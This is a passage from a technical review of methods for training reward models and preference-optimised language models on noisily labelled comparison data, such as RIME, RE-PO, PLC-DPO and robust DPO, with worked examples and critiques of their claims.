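Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on three manipulation tasks and three locomotion tasks with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped. They compared it with PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. The table shows success rates for the manipulation tasks and total reward for the locomotion tasks, averaged over five noise rates.

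| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 50.1% | **85.7%** |
| Sweep-into | 19.1% | **52.0%** |
| Hammer | 26.2% | **42.3%** |
| Walker | 692 | **838** |
| Cheetah | **605** | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | **416** |

The thresholds are not always necessary. Cheng and colleagues also tried dropping a growing share of the largest-loss pairs, up to 30%. When 30% of labels were flipped, this simpler rule raised PEBBLE's success rate on Button-press from 22.0% to 74.1%, close to RIME's 80.0%. On Hammer, RIME did better, at 58.5% compared with 37.6%, though results varied widely between runs. RIME also needs more labels as noise increases. On Button-press with 30% of labels flipped, its success rate was 38.8% with 10,000 labels and 80.0% with 20,000.

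In one experiment, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices differed from those of a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Some of the disagreement may reflect different ideas of a good backflip rather than labeling errors.

*TREND*, by Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), uses three reward models in a cycle. The first selects pairs for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Each selects the 60% of pairs in the batch with the smallest losses. TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task, which the robot imitates before and during its training on preferences.

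With 40% of the labels flipped, TREND succeeded about 80% of the time or more on Button-press, Drawer-open and Hammer. Much of this success came from the demonstrations. On Button-press, PEBBLE failed completely, the three reward models without demonstrations succeeded about 40% of the time, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. When PEBBLE was given the same demonstration, it no longer failed completely but still fell well short of TREND.

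On Hammer, selection raised the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80%. A perfect ranking would have raised it to 100%, because the models kept exactly 60% of the pairs. When each model selected its own pairs, the robot did worse than when the models exchanged selections in a cycle, but better than with no selection. This matches CRM's self-review result, so the exchange seems to help, although selection also helps without it.

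Huang and colleagues also used preference labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that can compare images. On Drawer-open, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, and TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks, up to 50% of the labels were wrong and TREND performed poorly, as any method would when the labels carry almost no information.

### Are the hard pairs errors?

Small-loss selection works best when labels are flipped at random. Suppose a reward model judges 75% of pairs correctly, whether or not their labels are flipped. If 40% of the labels are flipped, the model disagrees with 45% of all labels. Two thirds of these are flipped, and the rest are correct labels on pairs that the model misjudges. If only 5% of the labels are flipped, the model disagrees with 27.5% of all labels, and about one in seven of these is flipped, so a filter that removes them would remove mostly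 correct labels.

Removing correct labels can still improve the final model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a preference dataset in half, trained a DPO model on each half and measured its loss on the other. They repeated this three times and ranked the pairs by average loss. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier pairs, meaning those with lower loss. On UltraFeedback, keeping the easier half raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, from 12.5% to 28.9% for a Mistral model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama model. Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, which may explain part of the gain, but the win rates also rose substantially after correcting for length.

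Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are mostly too difficult for the model, not mislabelled. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, performance did not recover. This rules out most of those labels being wrong, but a substantial minority still could be. If 30% were wrong, flipping every label in the group would leave 70% wrong. Larger models could also use more of the hard pairs, which is stronger evidence because they would have no obvious reason to benefit from pairs that were simply errors. The best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model, although these figures come from curves fitted to ten runs per model.

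They also found that presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them. The benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, which casts some doubt on the value of CRM's curriculum.

Another approach is to remove close calls, regardless of which response was labeled better. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, ranked HH-RLHF pairs by the gap between the two scores. They asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the recorded labels. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it agreed with fewer than half and contradicted itself more often.

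Training on the 40% to 60% of pairs with the largest gaps produced better language models. Llama 2's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was 80.1% with all the data, 80.5% with the best random subset, and 89.8% with the selected pairs. Lin and colleagues report that keeping 50% to 60% of pairs worked best and that results generally declined as they cut the share to 40%, the lowest they tried, although the smallest of their three models did best at 40%. The reward models' accuracy on test labels hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed the improvement.

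Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They measure how far the loss from a single label departs from the loss averaged over many annotators, and conclude that larger margins reduce this error. But they treat the margin and the probability of the label as independent, although the Bradley-Terry model derives one from the other. Without that assumption, the error for a pair with margin m is m(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.09 at m = 0.2 and 0.14 at m = 3, so the pair with the smaller margin has the smaller error.

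Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of small-loss selection. They compute margins with a DPO-trained model and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They report that this beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, across four datasets and for both reward models and DPO. They reason that a pair with a small margin produces a larger update, so the model learns more from it.

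That argument assumes that no margin is negative. Qi and colleagues describe negative margins as undesirable, but their rule ranks pairs by signed value and therefore selects the most negative ones first. If the scoring model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every selected pair is one on which it disagrees. The three rules treat the same pairs very differently:

| Rule | m = 3 | m = 0.2 | m = −3 |
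|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss (CRM, Gao and colleagues) | Keeps first | Keeps next | Drops first |
| Largest gap in either direction (Lin and colleagues) | Keeps first | Drops first | Keeps first |
| Largest loss (Qi and colleagues) | Drops first | Keeps next | Keeps first |

All three groups report improvements, even though two of them applied opposite rules to versions of UltraFeedback. The results may depend on the scoring model, the share of data kept and the test. A large loss is therefore not reliable evidence of a flipped label in normally collected preference data. It is better evidence when many labels are wrong at random, or when the reward model is already accurate on similar pairs.

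### Training for one or two epochs

Co-teaching guards against memorisation over a long training run, but CRM trained its reward models for only two epochs, and Gao and colleagues trained with DPO for one. In the first epoch, the model computes each pair's loss before training on that pair, so a small loss cannot mean that it has memorised the label. Confirmation bias is also weaker, because training on a flipped pair can affect only the selection of similar pairs until the model sees the flipped pair again.

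Flipped labels still harm training in such a short run by weakening the average signal from each pair and making the updates noisier. With 40% of labels flipped, standard training on HH-RLHF lost eight points of accuracy in two epochs. Selection can help by removing the conflicting updates that flipped labels produce, even when there is little memorisation to prevent.

But the model has little time to learn to tell correct labels from wrong ones. At ε = 0.4, co-teaching's ten-epoch schedule would still keep 92% of each batch in the second epoch, so a short run would end before the filter had much effect. CRM keeps a fixed share of pairs, so it drops 40% from the start, when the models' rankings are close to random. In a one-epoch run, the model never sees those pairs again. A developer could instead lower the share of pairs kept gradually over the first few hundred batches.

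Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every pair before the main run, using models that have finished training on other pairs. This requires six extra runs, each on half the data, which together use as much compute as three full epochs. The main run itself lasts one epoch or less.

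## Can doubtful preferences be relabelled or used without their labels?

Filtering out a doubtful pair also discards two responses that the reward model could still learn from. To keep them, a developer can reverse the label, soften it towards one half, or replace it with one predicted by a model.

Each option changes the target t, the probability that training asks the reward model to give the recorded order. The loss becomes

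−t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m),

and the pair pushes its margin upwards with a strength of t − σ(m). The recorded label has t = 1 and a reversed label has t = 0. Softening to t = 0.5 is not the same as dropping the pair. At m = 3, a dropped pair exerts no push, while a pair with t = 0.5 pushes the margin down with a strength of 0.45, because it asks for equal scores.

### Why reversing needs stronger evidence than dropping

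Reversing a label corrects it only if it was flipped, and otherwise introduces an error. Suppose a developer acts on every label that contradicts the reward model from the previous section, which judges 75% of pairs correctly whether or not their labels are flipped.

| Wrong labels at the start | Wrong after dropping | Wrong after reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 25% |
| 40% | 18% | 25% |

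Reversing every label that contradicts the model's prediction replaces the annotators' choices with the model's, so the share of wrong labels becomes the model's error rate. Dropping those labels loses much of the data, but the remaining labels are cleaner. Reversal improves a group of labels only if more than half of them are wrong. RIME, the robot-control method, is much stricter and reverses a label only if the model assigns it a probability below 0.001.

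### Correction by vote

One way to get stronger evidence is to combine several reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. They averaged the ten margins for each pair and called the result its preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on those labels.

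The pair with the prompt "How do you study for a test efficiently?" had a strength of −5.86. The annotator had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. In a pair with a strength of 0.003, both responses to a request for a running routine were similar questions. In a pair with a strength of 9.16, one response refused to give a singer's home address and the other supplied it.

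Wang and colleagues then sorted the validation pairs by strength and compared the labels with GPT-4's choices in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the strongest group, 54.4% near zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data:

| Part of the data, by preference strength | Validation accuracy when used alone |
|---|---|
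| Lowest 20% | Below chance |
| 20% to 40% | About 50% |
| 40% to 90% | Clearly above chance |
| Highest 10% | Above chance, but not the best, with signs of overfitting |

After Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the lowest 20%, those pairs trained a reward model about as well as normal data, which they take as confirmation that the labels were wrong. But the same result could occur if nobody had made a mistake. Suppose that people split 60 to 40 on every pair and the vote picks out the labels from the 40%. A reward model trained only on those labels would learn the minority's preferences and match about 40% of the validation labels. Reversing them would raise this to about 60%. GPT-4's judgments on the lowest group are better evidence of error, though they cover only the most extreme pairs and may reflect the majority's tastes.

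*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, tried two corrections on the full dataset. One reverses the labels with the lowest preference strength, such as the bottom 10%. The other gives every pair the soft target σ(preference strength), which is 0.003 for the study pair, 0.50 for the running pair and 0.9999 for the address pair. The soft target in effect discards the recorded label, because if the annotator had chosen the other response, the strength would change sign and the training signal would stay the same, apart from that label's small influence on the ten models.

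GPT-4-turbo compared the resulting language models with one trained on an ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts per task:

| Task | Reversed labels, win / tie / loss | Soft targets, win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 66 / 24 / 10 | 69 / 24 / 7 |
| Helpfulness | 20 / 60 / 20 | 24 / 60 / 16 |
| Summarisation | 53 / 5 / 42 | 64 / 8 / 28 |

Most of the benefit was in harmlessness. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels on harmful prompts are especially noisy. It is also possible that the vote settled a conflict within HH-RLHF, where some annotators rewarded compliance and others rewarded refusal. On summarisation, a third variant kept every recorded label but asked for larger score differences on pairs with high preference strength. It won 65 comparisons and lost 25, so relabelling explains little of the gain there. (As printed, the formula for this variant subtracts the strength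 outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. It presumably belongs inside the logistic function.)

The ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the corrected ones on the original validation labels, but not on GPT-4's labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary model fitting noise, but memorising random mistakes in the training set cannot improve accuracy on new pairs. The ordinary model must have learned a pattern that recurs in the crowdworkers' choices, which could be a shared bias or a shared preference, and the correction removed it.

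### Weighing the label against the model

A vote of reward models ignores how reliable the annotators are. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the noise rate ε is 0.2 and the reward model gives the recorded order a probability of 0.1. The label could have arisen in two ways:

- The recorded order is right and the annotator reported it correctly, with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
- The opposite order is right and the annotator made a mistake, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

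The probability that the label is correct is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. In general, if p is the model's probability for the recorded order,

w = p(1 − ε) / [p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε].

With p = σ(m), the log-odds that the label is correct are m + log((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.2 the second term is 1.39, so the label is more likely wrong than right only if the margin m is below −1.39. With more reliable annotators, at ε = 0.1, the margin must be below −2.20.

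*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses w as the training target t. The method alternates between two steps, known as expectation-maximisation. It first calculates w for each pair from the current model and the annotator's estimated reliability, which is 1 − ε for that person. It then updates the language model with these targets and moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels. In practice, both updates happen in every batch, and the reliability moves a tenth of the way towards that average each time.

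With the DPO loss, the update always favours the response the annotator chose, provided the annotator is right more than half the time. The push on the margin is w − p, and w is then always larger than p because the label is itself some evidence that the annotator's choice is correct. This contradicts the claim by Cao and colleagues that a small w reverses the update, towards the response the annotator rejected. The table shows the push at ε = 0.2.

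| Model's probability for the recorded order, p | Probability that the label is correct, w | Ordinary push, 1 − p | RE-PO's push, w − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

RE-PO therefore reduces a label's weight towards zero when the model strongly contradicts it, but never reverses the label. The margin can still move against the label, but only because of what the model learns from other pairs. This makes RE-PO safer than reversing labels when the model is mistaken. It also reduces the influence of a wrong label more than fixed-weight bootstrapping, which leaves most of that influence in place.

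On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama model. It also improved three other preference losses on both models, though ordinary label smoothing did better in two of the eight comparisons. The size of the Mistral gain depends on the starting reliability, which was set to 0.9. At 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was only about 31%.

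Those datasets do not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as if they came from one person. MultiPref does identify them, and the version of its training set that Cao and colleagues used has 227 annotators. Estimating each annotator's reliability on this set raised the length-corrected win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Most annotators received high reliability estimates, and a smaller group received low ones. As with the simpler reliability model described earlier, a low estimate could reflect unusual tastes rather than carelessness.

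Cao and colleagues also prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. That assumption removes the main difficulty, which is that one label per pair is not enough to separate true preferences from mistakes. In tests that treated GPT-4o's choices as the truth and flipped some labels at random, the estimates followed the true reliabilities closely. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

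### Correct, flipped or tied

RE-PO has no separate treatment for pairs in which neither response is better, but *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds one. It gives each pair three weights, for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie, and uses them to mix three losses. The first is the ordinary DPO loss, the second is the same loss with the label reversed, and the third is log(1 + e^|m|), which is smallest when the margin m is zero.

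PLC-DPO sets the three weights by comparing a pair's margin with recent ones. It subtracts a running average of the margins from the pair's margin and divides by their standard deviation to get z. A high z favours "correct", a low z favours "flip", and the score for "tie" falls as z moves away from zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO, and the correction grows later. The correction is also stronger for pairs on which one of the three weights dominates.

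Because z measures a pair's margin relative to the average, a low value does not always mean that the model contradicts the label. If the average margin is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.2 has a z of −1.6. With equal starting weights and both temperature settings at 1, the flip weight would be 0.92, although the model slightly favours the recorded order. PLC-DPO would then push the margin down and could reverse a correct label on a close comparison.

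Cho and colleagues warn that the weights are not calibrated probabilities, and their measurements support this. When they flipped only 5% of the labels, the average flip weight was 0.265. When they flipped 20%, it was 0.473 on the flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unmodified pair 73% of the time, so the weights are informative but a poor basis for deciding whether any single label is wrong.

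The tie weight is less informative. With equal starting weights, "tie" can never have the largest weight. At z = 0, where the evidence is weakest, all three weights are equal and the method falls back on ordinary DPO. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.100 when most of them chose a tie. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tie loss lowered the average win rate against DPO only from 59.0% to 57.6%. Removing the reversed loss lowered it to 51.6%, and removing the gradual introduction lowered it to 48.9%, slightly worse than DPO.

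Reversal also did better in that experiment than reducing the weight of doubtful pairs, which reached 53.4%. PLC-DPO's advantage grew with the number of flips, as expected of a method that corrects them. On Nectar-60k, a preference dataset with relatively clean labels, it won 50.0% of comparisons with DPO on the original data and 72.3% after Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels. *ROPO* (2024), which combines filtering with a more tolerant loss, reached 69.3% on the same flipped data, so most of the benefit at that noise level did not require reversal. On the original data, though, ROPO won only 25.9%.

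Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5%, compared with 49.2% for RE-PO. RE-PO's result is hard to reconcile with the gains reported in its own paper. However, Cho and colleagues used one fixed set of settings for each method, and RE-PO is sensitive to its settings. They also used a different judge and mostly different models from the RE-PO paper.

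Confirmation bias is a risk because the policy being trained supplies the margins. Cho and colleagues limited it by correcting very little at first, with 1.9% of the total correction made in the first fifth of training. With 20% of labels flipped, extending the period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of the run hardly changed how well the weights identified flipped labels, and the average win rate on three tests rose from 71.0% to 73.6%.

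### Correction by perplexity

A small set of trusted pairs offers a starting point that does not depend on the noisy labels. PerpCorrect, which Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, uses about 50. It trains a separate language model on them with DPO and then measures how predictable each response is to that model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so text that the model considers likely has a low perplexity. For each noisy pair, PerpCorrect calculates

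log PPL(preferred) − log PPL(other).

If the average loss per token is 2.1 for the response labelled as preferred and 1.8 for the other, the difference is 0.3, which suggests a flip. (One passage in the paper states the rule the wrong way round.)

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of this difference, so if flips occur at random, the differences for flipped pairs mirror those for correct pairs. PerpCorrect fits two bell curves with opposite means and equal spreads, estimates ε from their relative sizes, and reverses the label of every pair whose difference lies beyond the point where the curves cross.

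Suppose ε = 0.2 and the curves have means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. They cross at 0.69, and reversing the label of every pair above that point lowers the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 11%. To move the curves further apart, PerpCorrect adds the pairs with the most extreme differences to the trusted set, reversing those that look like flips, and retrains the separate model. If the means moved to −2 and 2, only about 1.7% of labels would remain wrong. Kong and colleagues use the overlap between the curves to estimate this remaining error and keep the round with the smallest overlap.

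In tests with 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, PerpCorrect ranked test responses more accurately than DPO and two versions of DPO with a corrected loss. Random flips suit the method particularly well. If the real errors were mostly on close calls, their perplexity differences would lie near zero and would not form a separate curve. Whose preferences count as correct also depends on the trusted pairs, and 50 pairs cannot represent many kinds of disagreement.

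### Pairs without labels

DivideMix deletes suspect labels and learns from the images alone. For preference pairs, deleting a label is much closer to reversing it. A pair has a high loss because the reward model scores the other response higher, so the prediction that replaces the deleted label will usually be its opposite. If two reward models give the recorded order probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, their average is 0.25, and sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 0.10. Training on the pair with that target nearly reverses the original label.

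No one seems to have published an adaptation of DivideMix's full procedure to preference pairs. The closest relative is Semi-DPO, a method for image generators that Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*. They point out that one image may look better while the other follows the prompt more closely, yet each pair has only a single label for the overall winner. Semi-DPO uses several reward models to divide the data. Pairs on which the models agree keep their labels, and the rest lose theirs and receive pseudo-labels from the image generator itself. Liu and colleagues found that adding reward models produced a cleaner starting set and better results. However, when two qualities conflict, a pseudo-label still favours one of them, repeating whatever trade-off the generator learned from the agreed pairs.

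Other semi-supervised methods deal with too few labels rather than wrong ones. SURF, which Park and colleagues introduced for robot control in 2022, starts with some labelled pairs of clips and many unlabelled ones. It gives an unlabelled pair a pseudo-label only if the reward model is very confident in that label. Semi-supervised reward modelling, which He and colleagues proposed for language in 2024, similarly labels pairs, keeps those the model is confident about, retrains the model and repeats the process.

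A confident pseudo-label adds little by itself. If the model already gives one order a probability of 0.99, training on that order produces a loss gradient of only 0.01 in size with respect to the margin. The pair becomes more useful when the model must make the same choice on an altered version that it finds harder, which is why SURF also trains on shortened clips. Confident pseudo-labels can also repeat errors that annotators share. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, a reward model may become most confident on pairs with a large difference in length and spread that bias to the unlabelled data.

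Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, assign pseudo-labels to single responses that nobody has compared with an alternative. With this added data, a Mistral model trained on 1% of UltraFeedback's pairs beat strong baselines trained on 10%. They also ran a toy test with lists of random words, in which the shortest word counted as better than the longest. The method used 10 to 100 labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples, and it stayed ahead of the baselines when they swapped 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels. At 50% the labels carry no information about word length, so any advantage there must come from something other than the labels. The test shows at most that unpaired data can help when a few labels are wrong and the rule is very simple.

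### Which alterations leave a preference unchanged?

Consistency regularisation needs an altered pair on which the correct choice is still known. A small change is more likely to reverse the correct choice when the two responses have similar scores. If a rewrite lowers the better response's score by 0.5, that response still ranks first when the original score gap m is 3, but not when m is 0.2.

| Alteration | What it does to the pair | Can it change the preference? |
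|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | Exchanges the first and second positions | No, but the label must change position too |
| Different dropout masks | Leaves the text as it is | No |
| Paraphrasing | Changes wording, and often length or tone | Yes |
| Cropping | Removes part of each clip or response | Yes, if the deciding part is lost |
| Mixing representations | Creates a blend that nobody can read | Nobody can check |

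Swapping the order of two responses is safe because, as *ROPO* notes, the correct label reverses too. An ordinary reward model learns nothing from the swap because it scores each response separately, so its margin changes sign automatically. Swapping is useful for a language model that reads both responses together and may favour the first. If that model gives response A a 0.8 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, a consistency penalty can reduce the gap without needing a label for which response is better.

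Paraphrasing text is the obvious counterpart to cropping a photograph, but it can change the features people base their choice on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that length, detail and format were the most common causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A rewrite that turns a list into a paragraph could therefore change the preference without changing any facts. Rewriting the prompt could also change the preference if it removes an ambiguity or a request for a certain style.

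Cropping suits robot clips in which the behaviour is much the same throughout, such as a steady walk. It is less suitable when a robot handles a hammer well for most of the clip and drops it at the end, or when a written answer's only error is in the last line.

Mixing leaves the text unchanged and instead averages the model's internal representations of two pairs, combining the two preferred responses with each other and the two other responses with each other. If the averaging happens just before the final linear layer, the margins are averaged too. Mixing a correct pair at m = 3 equally with a flip at m = −3 gives a margin of zero, and the flip's push falls from 0.95 to 0.25. However, mixing weakens correct labels on pairs the model misjudges just as much as it weakens wrong labels. Mixing in earlier layers doesn't affect the margin in such a simple way.

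Dropout is the safest source of variation, because it changes only which units are active and leaves the text the same. Wang and colleagues passed each text through the reward model twice with different dropout masks. They added a loss that draws the two representations together and pushes those of different texts apart. Language models trained with the resulting reward models did slightly better in comparisons judged by GPT-4, and reinforcement learning was more stable. The loss was applied to representations, not predicted preferences, so the experiment does not test consistency regularisation on unlabelled pairs. Dropout also creates only small variations, and a reward model can give the same wrong answer under every mask.

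## Can the preference loss be corrected for wrong labels?

Filtering and relabelling both require a decision about each doubtful pair. A developer can avoid those decisions by changing the loss so that the effects of wrong labels cancel on average. To do this, the developer has to assume how many labels are wrong, but doesn't need to know which ones.

### Two corrections from classification

Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to modify a two-class loss so that its average over noisy labels equals the original loss on correct labels. Patrini and colleagues extended this to many classes with their transition matrix. They also proposed forward correction, which changes the prediction instead of the loss. The network still predicts the true class, but training multiplies its probabilities by the matrix before comparing them with the recorded label.

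For preference pairs with noise rate ε, forward correction gives the loss

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

The term in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label, whether it is correct or flipped. It can't fall below ε, so the loss on any pair is at most −log ε, which is 2.30 at ε = 0.1. The gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude w − p, the same as in RE-PO, so it shrinks toward zero when the model strongly favors the response that the label rejects.

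### Robust DPO

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied the 2013 approach to preference pairs. Let L(w, l) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary loss on the recorded order, and let L(l, w) = −log σ(−m) be the loss on the reversed order. The corrected loss is a weighted sum, aL(w, l) + bL(l, w), and the task is to find a and b.

Suppose response A is better than B. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the pair contributes aL(A, B) + bL(B, A). With probability ε the label is a flip, and the pair contributes aL(B, A) + bL(A, B). The average is

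[(1 − ε)a + εb] L(A, B) + [εa + (1 − ε)b] L(B, A).

For this to equal L(A, B), the loss on a correct label, the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. That gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

At m = 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13 on a correct label and 2.13 on a flipped one. With a flip rate of ε = 0.4, the corrected loss is −3.87 on the correct label and 6.13 on the flipped one. Their average, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.13, which matches the ordinary loss on the correct label, as intended.

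The corrected loss is right on average, but individual losses vary far more. On a pair with margin m, the losses for a flipped label and a correct one now differ by m/(1 − 2ε) instead of m. The table shows the weights and the resulting standard deviation of the loss when the true margin is 2. The last column gives 1/(1 − 2ε)². According to Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, robust DPO needs that many times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels.

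| ε | Weight on recorded order | Weight on reversed order | Standard deviation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.75 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 4.9 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 9.9 | 100 times |

Much of this increase in variance probably comes from the labels themselves, since a label that is wrong with probability ε = 0.4 carries only 0.03 bits of information. Multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε would stop the variance from growing, but it would shrink the useful signal by the same factor.

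Robust DPO pushes harder than ordinary DPO towards every recorded label, including the wrong ones. The corrected loss equals L(w, l) − εm/(1 − 2ε), so it adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the ordinary push. This constant is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the updates are more aggressive in the right direction on correct labels and in the wrong direction on flipped ones, and that the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones because there are more of them.

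Robust DPO's correction only works if similar pairs with conflicting labels keep each other's margins from growing. On a single pair, the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows. If a model can memorise each label separately, training keeps increasing the margins, so robust DPO does not protect against memorisation in a long training run.

The bound itself covers a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. It says that the shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

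(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs, provided that the starting model's responses are varied enough. For full neural networks, the corresponding bound on the parameters includes an error that more data does not remove. The theory takes ε as given, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation.

In the main test, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 after 1,000 steps, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the flipped data reached 0.88. The conditions were favourable, because the flips were random and the researchers had already removed nearly tied pairs, those whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less.

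### Conservative DPO

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, has almost the same formula with a plus sign:

(1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w).

This is label smoothing, with a target of 1 − ε for the recorded order. The push is 1 − ε − σ(m), which reaches zero at m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 0.41 at ε = 0.4. Beyond this point, training pushes the margin back down. This stops the model from becoming extremely confident from one label, but it does little to weaken the push from a flipped label that the model contradicts. At m = −3 and ε = 0.1, smoothing reduces the push only from 0.95 to 0.85.

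Smoothing also moves the average result further from the truth. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A and that annotators then record the wrong choice 10% of the time. The share of labels naming A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With unlimited data and the correct ε, the losses lead to different answers:

| Loss | Learned probability that A wins | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
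| Conservative DPO | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Forward correction | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Robust DPO | 0.80 | 1.39 |

Flipped labels already pull the probability towards one half, and smoothing pulls it further. In a film-review test by Chowdhury and colleagues, conservative DPO scored 0.83, below ordinary DPO. They criticise forward correction as biased, along with conservative DPO, because its average loss differs from the loss on clean labels. It does differ, but forward correction still has its minimum at the correct probability.

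### Symmetric losses

Some losses cancel random flips without any estimate of ε. A loss ℓ(m) is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) always equals the same constant, K. The average loss on a pair with true margin m is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε[K − ℓ(m)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

A loss is symmetric if its values at m and −m add up to the same constant for every margin m. With such a loss, flipping labels with probability ε multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant. If ε is the same for every pair and below one half, neither change affects which model has the lowest average loss. The ordinary preference loss is not symmetric, since its values at m and −m add up to 1.39 when m = 0 and 3.10 when m = 3, so this result does not apply to it.

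The simplest bounded example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(m), for which K is 1. The magnitude of its gradient with respect to the margin is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.25 at m = 0 but only about 0.05 at m = 3 and m = −3. A label that strongly contradicts the model therefore has little effect. This protects the model from flipped labels but also makes its confident mistakes hard to correct.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the DPO loss with symmetric losses in a method called SymPO. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, the resulting reward ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. It also proves that a correct ranking is enough for the trained language model to get a higher average reward than the starting model.

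The ranking guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary DPO would also rank every pair correctly given unlimited data and a model that can fit each pair's probability. Random flips at a rate below one half don't change which response gets more labels. The advantage of a symmetric loss is that these flips don't change which model minimizes it, even when the model is too limited to fit every pair.

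A correct ranking also leaves out how strong the preference is. If 60% of people prefer A, the average sigmoid loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 1. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses cannot recover the size of the reward. A filter that removes every minority label causes the same problem when opinion is divided.

The first test of the losses used pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit usually labelled as preferred. Training ran for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs, long enough for memorisation to affect the results. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 58.3% with the ordinary loss and 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. The ramp loss, a straight-line version of the sigmoid loss, reached 70.8%.

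The improvement was smaller for language models. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for one epoch on 20,000 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini compared the Llama model's responses with reference responses.
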